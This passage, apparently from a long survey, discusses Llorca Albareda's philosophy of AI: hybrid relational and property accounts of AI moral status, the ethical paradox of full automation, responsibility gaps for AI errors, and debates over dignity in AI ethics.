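A fairly simple case tests whether the properties-first option differs from the property view. Two beings have exactly the same mind, but one has friends and the other has been alone on an island since birth. If both have moral status, the mind alone is enough, and the option is no different from the property view. If only the one with friends has it, people may do what they like to the other, which is the same result that makes purely relational theories hard to accept.

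The property view already allows relations to add duties, so it would not help a defender to point out that people owe their friends more than they owe strangers. Hardly anyone who bases moral status on sentience denies that parents have special duties to their own children. Appealing to the islander's capacity for relationships would not help either, because a capacity is a property. So this version does seem to collapse. Korsgaard's version doesn't, because the valued thing needs no special property of its own. But it only gains value, which Tomás's letters have even though no one can wrong them.

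The relations-first option is more promising, but it can also collapse. If the relationship merely causes the chatbot to acquire a disposition, and the disposition then matters by itself, the result is a property view with an added explanation of where the property comes from. To remain a hybrid, the theory must hold that the disposition matters only within the relationship. Then the disposition's value would presumably end when Tomás died, and moral status that lapses with someone else's death is rather weak. Llorca Albareda doesn't say which version he means.

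### Pezzano's objection and the reply

The first response to the article, Pezzano's *The Concept of Property Between Technology, Anthropology and Ontology* (2024), went online three days before the article itself. Pezzano liked the general approach but thought it risked treating relations as an alternative to properties. In ontology, the study of what exists, relations usually count as a kind of property. For example, a sheet of paper can have the categorical property of being rectangular (a categorical property describes what a thing is like), the dispositional property of being tearable, and the relational property of being on top of the desk.

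Giacomo Pezzano, of the University of Turin, used these kinds of property to separate three pictures of the human being. In the first, humans have a fixed essence, such as reason. In the second, they have capabilities that they can develop in different ways, as in Martha Nussbaum's work. In the third, they have no nature of their own and consist entirely of relations. Pezzano thought there were good reasons to give up the fixed essence, but he found it much less clear that the capabilities should be given up too. He proposed adding a fourth criterion to Llorca Albareda's three, namely which kinds of property each model attributes to humans and to technologies.

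If being someone's friend is a property, then "a being has moral status because of its properties" is true on both views, and the dispute is about whether the relevant properties are intrinsic or relational. A hybrid view is then easy to define, but its defenders still have to specify which properties of each kind are needed for moral status.

In his reply of 23 February 2024, Llorca Albareda accepts that he was unclear about whether relations are properties, and says in a footnote that he won't settle the question there. His main answer is that no kind of property works alone. Dispositions depend on categorical properties and need relations in which to develop, and relations need both dispositions and categorical properties. He therefore asks for a "complex" anthropology that studies how these kinds overlap and complement one another. This is plausible about human beings, but it leaves open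 which combination gives a being moral status.

The reply also goes further on whether properties need a bearer, meaning a thing that has them. Some philosophers think that the suffering or the interest is what matters morally, and that the being's "status" adds nothing. Llorca Albareda takes this view seriously and says that without a bearer, the concept of moral status loses much of its appeal. He does not apply this to particular systems, but chatbots illustrate the problem. Tomás's companion could be the underlying model, which also serves many other people, or the stored memories, or the character that the model and memories produce together, and it isn't obvious which of these anyone could wrong.

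### Digital anthropology

The fullest version of the complex anthropology appeared in Spanish that July. In *Repensando la antropología digital*, Linares-Peralta and Llorca Albareda (2024) examine four ways of redrawing the line between humans and machines. The first is to look harder for the distinguishing property, usually consciousness. The second is to widen the idea of a person to include robots and digital characters. The third is to replace the old categories with a new one, as Floridi does when he treats both humans and machines as structures of information. The fourth, which they attribute to Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, is to drop the question of what things are and look only at relations. Linares-Peralta and Llorca Albareda think the first three reduce the study of human beings to a list of what exists, and that the fourth discards too much.

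Their alternative, which they call "structurist", comes from the Spanish thinkers Pedro Laín Entralgo and Xavier Zubiri. On this view, a human being is an open structure with biological, psychological and social sides, and each feature gets its significance from its place in the whole. They point out that human and chimpanzee genomes are about 99 per cent alike, and cite a hypothesis that small genetic changes made the human brain much more connected, so that similar parts formed a different kind of whole. Biology also leaves humans unfinished, so they have to complete themselves through culture, other people and tools. Human properties thus make relations possible, and those relations in turn change how humans develop.

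Llorca Albareda and Raúl Linares-Peralta, who also held an FPU contract at Granada, use this to explain how digital technology affects people. It encloses them among similar opinions, treats all information as equivalent and strips it of context, all of which makes it harder to tell true claims from false ones. They say much less about what humans might owe to machines, and the theory is hard to extend to that question. It starts from a living body that has to complete itself to survive, and a chatbot has no such body. This could be a reason to deny that AI has moral status, or a sign that the theory covers only humans. They don't choose between these readings, though they mention in passing that new entities such as robots open the possibility of moral consideration.

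### Relational proposals since 2025

Cases like Tomás's are no longer hypothetical. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) discuss the companion app Replika, whose maker changed the companions' behaviour in 2023. Users on an online forum said their companions had been "lobotomized", and the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent.

Pasandi and Pasandi propose regulating such systems by the depth of the relationship, in four tiers from mere tool use to a deep bond, without waiting to learn whether any of them is conscious. At the top tier, a company would have to prepare users before altering a companion's personality, and vulnerable people would get extra protection. These rules are sensible, and nearly all of them protect the user. Pasandi and Pasandi appeal to a property, consciousness, at the one point where the AI's own moral standing is at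 stake. They argue for precaution towards the AI because wrongly denying moral standing to a possibly conscious being would be worse than wrongly granting it.

They also cite an experiment with 1,163 participants as support for the relational approach. People were more inclined to give an AI moral consideration if it had a physical body, behaved helpfully, made independent decisions or expressed emotion. But these are features of the machine, at least as people perceive it, so the result fits rather well with Sætra's complaint that how people relate to things depends on the properties of those things.

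*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) argues that social AI poses a different problem for both property and relational accounts, because companies design it to display the traits and forms of interaction that people respond to morally in one another. The appearance of a moral relationship is then poor evidence of a real one, so a theory needs some further basis for telling them apart.

This supports Llorca Albareda's case against a purely relational view, but it also counts against his relations-first option. The chatbot may be good at cheering Tomás up because that keeps him subscribing. Llorca Albareda would need a way to exclude such relationships, and the obvious one is his other option's requirement that a friendship be authentic and mutual. A defender of a property view like the one in *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* could then ask why a machine that met this requirement would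 need the relationship to have moral status.

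## Work, responsibility and dignity, 2024–2026

In *The Ethical Paradox of Automation* (August 2025), Llorca Albareda takes the question of moral status that Tomás's chatbot raises for one machine and one user, and asks it about machines that would do everybody's job. The argument relies on the properties of those machines and makes little use of the hybrid view he had defended the year before.

### The ethical paradox of automation

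He concedes that many people dispute the prediction of full automation, and that it seemed hardly conceivable with the technology of the time. He asks whether people should want it if they could have it, and answers that it would be good for them but that the means would be morally unacceptable. The argument has three steps:

1. Work is structurally bad. It has no intrinsic goods, and people do not need it to obtain other valuable goods.
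2. Automating all work is better than automating some of it.
3. Full automation would require AI systems that are conscious and highly rational, and such systems would have moral status.

In FiloLab's summary, the project is unacceptable because people ought not to use beings with that status as instruments. The premises don't contradict one another, so this is a paradox only in the loose sense that people have good reason to want something they could get only by doing wrong.

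The phrase "structurally bad" comes from John Danaher, who argued in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that the labour market makes work bad for most people because employers have a lot of power over how workers live, the market distributes rewards unfairly, and jobs take up people's thoughts as well as their hours. His complaint is about the system in which everyone has to find a job, so the fact that someone has a kind boss and an interesting job doesn't refute it. Danaher defines work as activity done for economic reward, so a person who builds furniture for pleasure isn't working.

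That definition makes it much easier to argue that work has no intrinsic goods. It treats a cabinetmaker's satisfaction in a well-made joint as a good of cabinetmaking, which could go on without customers, and counts only things like unpaid overtime as part of work. The argument resembles the one in the ageing papers, which attributes every good of old age to the passage of time. If Llorca Albareda means "work" in Danaher's sense, his claim is plausible but less striking than it sounds.

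He also has to show that people can get the goods of work in other ways. The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four besides money: excellence, community, social contribution and recognition. Scripter (2026) notes in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that a common response to worries about automation is that people can find such goods elsewhere, often in better activities. This is convincing for excellence and community, which an amateur choir can supply, but less so for social contribution. People volunteer at a food bank because others need the help, and in a fully automated world a machine would already have given it. Automation might therefore remove this good from life outside work too.

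The response may also come too early for people living through what Scripter calls a transitional era. A bookkeeper who loses her job at fifty, while her friends keep theirs, can't move to a society that has learned to live without jobs.

Cases like hers are a reason to prefer full automation to partial automation, which could leave some people without an income and others competing for the jobs that machines do badly. But a lot depends on how society shares the remaining work. If machines did 95 per cent of it and everyone shared the rest equally, a forty-hour week would shrink to two hours. Most of what Danaher complains about would probably shrink too, because employers have little power over someone who works two hours a week. And if unconscious machines could do that 95 per cent, people would get nearly all the benefit without needing any conscious workers for it, and the paradox would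 concern only the last two hours.

The moral step is stronger, partly because the machines he describes are rational as well as conscious. According to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), the dominant theory of moral status is pathocentrism, the view that a being's moral status depends on its capacity to suffer. An engineer who accepted that theory might try to build workers that are conscious but cannot suffer. A Kantian would still object to using a rational, conscious being merely as a means.

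Another proposal is to build machines that want to serve. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing beings with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Paying them and letting them resign would be more respectful. But then conscious beings would be selling their labour again, and if the labour market is what makes work bad, work would presumably be bad for them too.

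### Could unconscious machines do all the work?

Llorca Albareda calls consciousness "economically necessary" for full automation. On the natural reading, this is weaker than saying that no unconscious machine could do the work, since such a machine might be possible but too expensive or unpopular to replace people everywhere. The claim is still the premise most open to doubt. It could be true because of what consciousness does in a mind, or because of what customers want.

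Bales offers some support for the idea that consciousness does something useful. Prominent theories hold that consciousness arises from certain cognitive or information-processing capacities. Future AI systems might have these capacities, so people should take seriously the possibility that such systems will be conscious. Bales thinks nobody can confidently rule out that machines will, in the long run, have the full range of human mental capacities.

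However, Bales's argument establishes only a possibility, while the automation paper's argument depends on a necessity. Llorca Albareda would have to show that some jobs require exactly the capacities that produce consciousness, and that no other design could do those jobs at a reasonable price. Just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, a machine might do a lawyer's job differently from a lawyer.

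AI agents do much more now than when the paper came out. In late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. This is far from full automation, and programming suits them unusually well because a computer can test the result immediately, which isn't possible with work such as raising a child. Still, "hardly conceivable" already seems too strong for a lot of office work.

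Their success at these tasks does not show whether they are conscious. If they aren't, then a lot of difficult and well-paid intellectual work never required consciousness, and only the remaining jobs can support the premise. If they are, then people are already using conscious beings as instruments under partial automation, and stopping short of full automation would not avoid the wrong. In either case, the line between partial and full automation matters less than the paper's argument requires.

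In some of the jobs that are left, people may be paying partly for consciousness. Llorca Albareda, Belén Liedo and María Victoria Martínez-López wrote about social care robots in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, published in *AI & Society* in 2025. According to FiloLab's summary, they distinguish three levels of trust: rational, motivational, and personal or intimate. They think people can trust a robot at the rational level and, in a thin sense, at the motivational one. But they think people cannot have intimate relationships with robots, and that some care, especially for highly dependent people, requires intimate trust.

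This is probably the best support for the premise in his own work. If a dying man wants someone beside him who cares, a machine that feels nothing can't meet that need, however gently it treats him. Something similar may be true of work that depends on moral judgement. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) reports that some researchers suggest a conscious AI might make more reliable ethical decisions because it would understand suffering from experience.

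Yet the market rewards what customers can detect, and nobody can inspect a carer's inner life. A company that sold a convincing imitation of a conscious carer would undercut one that sold a conscious one, supposing anyone knew how to make one. So the care example gives a moral reason to want a conscious carer, but not much economic reason to build one. The care paper also proposes that people judge whether they can trust a whole team of humans and robots, with robots useful for some parts of care and humans still there for the rest. That looks like an argument for partial automation, at least for care.

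According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson considers a fully autonomous, conscious AI "neither necessary nor desirable" and thinks robots should remain tools. This view would resolve the paradox. If Bryson is right that conscious machines are unnecessary, Llorca Albareda's argument becomes advice to designers to automate as much as they like but avoid making anything conscious.

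He could answer from his 2023 commentary with Díaz-Cobacho. If consciousness is enough for moral status but not required for it, an unconscious workforce might have moral status too, perhaps because its members have plans of their own that their owners keep frustrating. The paradox would then hold without its most doubtful premise. But it would depend on a much more disputed view about what can be wronged, and it would cast doubt on much automation that nobody now regards as wrong.

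### Responsibility for what AI systems do

Llorca Albareda's paper from AutAI's May 2024 seminar addresses who is responsible for the mistakes machines make at work. It first came out in 2024 as an extended abstract, *Uncovering the Gap*, in the proceedings of that year's conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the full article, *Uncovering the gap*, on 28 February 2025.

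He returns to the responsibility gap from the 2023 chapter and traces it to a missing condition for responsibility, namely control. People are normally responsible for what they control as agents, but nobody seems to control a system that has learned its own methods.

Daniel Tigard responds to the gap by arguing that responsibility is a richer and more flexible concept than those who pose the puzzle assume. Llorca Albareda cites Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp for the view that the gap is inconsistent or unimportant. Sebastian Köhler and Sven Nyholm offer new concepts to deal with it. Nyholm, for example, treats many robots as collaborators under human supervision, so that the supervisors remain responsible. Llorca Albareda sees strengths in all this work, but thinks its weaknesses mean that philosophers need to ask more systematically what kind of agent an AI system is.

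He considers whether an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, a moral agent that cannot, or no moral agent at all. He argues that in each case the responsibility gap is a problem that ethicists already had. If the system can bear responsibility, people should understand it as a responsible collective agent. In the other two cases, the gap is an instance of the "problem of many hands", the political theorist Dennis Thompson's name for situations in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it.

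Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumour. A company trained the system, contractors labelled the scans, a manager bought it, and a radiologist with forty more scans to read accepted its result. If the system is only a tool, responsibility has to be divided among these people, as it might be after a bridge collapse. This is the problem of many hands. If the system itself can be responsible, it is more like a company, which can be at fault even when no single employee is. Given the 2023 chapter's argument that AI systems can hardly qualify as responsible, Llorca Albareda presumably sees the case as a problem of many hands.

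This account fits the hospital well, but a case involving only one person is harder for it to explain. Someone might build a learning system alone, train it on her own data and run it at home, where one day it does serious harm she could not have foreseen. It may still seem unfair to blame her, even though nobody else contributed. Unpredictable learning was central to the responsibility gap as Andreas Matthias described it in 2004, and it doesn't depend on how many people are involved. Llorca Albareda could reply that hardly anyone builds AI this way, because most people start from a large company's model and text by millions of writers. He would be right in practice, but the reduction would then describe how the industry works without solving the original puzzle.

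The company comparison also needs more support. A company is a collective agent because it consists of people who act on its behalf. It is less obvious why an AI system that could answer for its actions would be a collective rather than a new kind of individual.

Llorca Albareda blames the confusion partly on AI ethics itself, which he says has paid too little attention to the boundaries of its subject. He now sees the "ethical proliferation" that Sætra and Danaher criticized as the root of the difficulty. He is more sympathetic to their complaint than he and Rueda were in 2023.

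He thinks a few things about the gap are specific to AI. The large, complex databases behind a system and the criteria developers use to train it are new things to be responsible for. AI systems are also more numerous and widespread than other technologies, so their failures have a greater impact. In the hospital example, whoever chose the training scans bears some responsibility even if every later step went as planned. This result is modest but probably the most useful in the paper, because an investigator can find out who chose the data without first deciding what kind of agent the system is.

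### The dispute about dignity

Llorca Albareda also co-wrote *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, an opinion article in the journal *Patterns*. In it, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) observe that the word "dignity" is spreading through ethical, legal and policy discussions of AI, although philosophers interpret it in many ways. They argue that using the word vaguely and uncritically can be counterproductive. The lead author is Rueda, who by then worked at the Spanish National Research Council.

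Bioethicists had a similar argument two decades earlier, when Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept that meant no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. People on both sides of debates about assisted dying appeal to dignity.

The same thing can happen with AI, for example when a care robot washes an old man. One person says the robot protects his dignity by sparing him the embarrassment of being naked in front of a stranger. Another says it violates his dignity because he deserves to be washed by a human being. They may agree on every fact about the robot, and they can't settle the matter by appealing to dignity. They would do better to talk about privacy and human contact, and to ask the man which he prefers.

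Two replies defend the concept. Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, agree with many of the criticisms but say that defining the term precisely is neither difficult nor burdensome. They think a precise concept could help researchers understand what makes people feel their dignity is affirmed, and lead to better designs than avoiding the concept would.

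The two sides are fairly close, since Rueda and colleagues object to unspecific use of "dignity" and Lamberton and colleagues propose to specify what it means. The remaining dispute is whether the word adds anything once someone has specified its meaning. If "this system respects dignity" means that it doesn't humiliate people, ignore their choices or treat them as interchangeable, a designer could work from that list and drop the word. A defender might answer that the word shows why these things belong together and helps people notice what is missing from the list. That seems reasonable, but it is a claim about how designers work, so comparing design projects would test it better than more philosophy.

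Santa Clara University's *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* criticizes the *Patterns* article more strongly, treating it as a proposal that AI ethics should stop using the word "dignity", which overstates the article's complaint about careless use. The Santa Clara piece makes a more interesting political argument, that dignity appears at the start of the UN Charter and supports the international order built after the Second World War, whereas the League of Nations Covenant of 1919 aimed at peace and security without mentioning dignity or rights.

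Vagueness may even have helped there, since states that disagreed about why people matter could still sign the same document. An engineer deciding whether a care robot may lock a door needs something more definite. The word "dignity" could therefore suit a treaty but be too vague for a design standard, and the complaint in the *Patterns* paper is most convincing when applied to such standards.

### Activity in 2026

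The public record for 2026 shows Llorca Albareda still working on AutAI's theme, though it contains no new article by him and no interview or press piece. The draft programme of reFIA's *International Conference of the Spanish Network for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in Santiago de Compostela, lists him in a two-hour symposium on AI and human autonomy on the morning of 5 November. AutAI's co-leader Blanca Rodríguez López coordinated the symposium. The other listed participants were Rueda, Miguel Moreno, Pablo Neira and David Mejía; all but Mejía are AutAI members. The programme gives no titles for individual contributions.

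Other speakers on the programme covered his earlier subjects. Migle Laukyte, of Pompeu Fabra University, had a plenary lecture that afternoon on AI status and the "failure of personhood". The next morning's sessions included "Responsibility without consciousness", a paper by David Casacuberta, Pablo Noriega and Óscar López.
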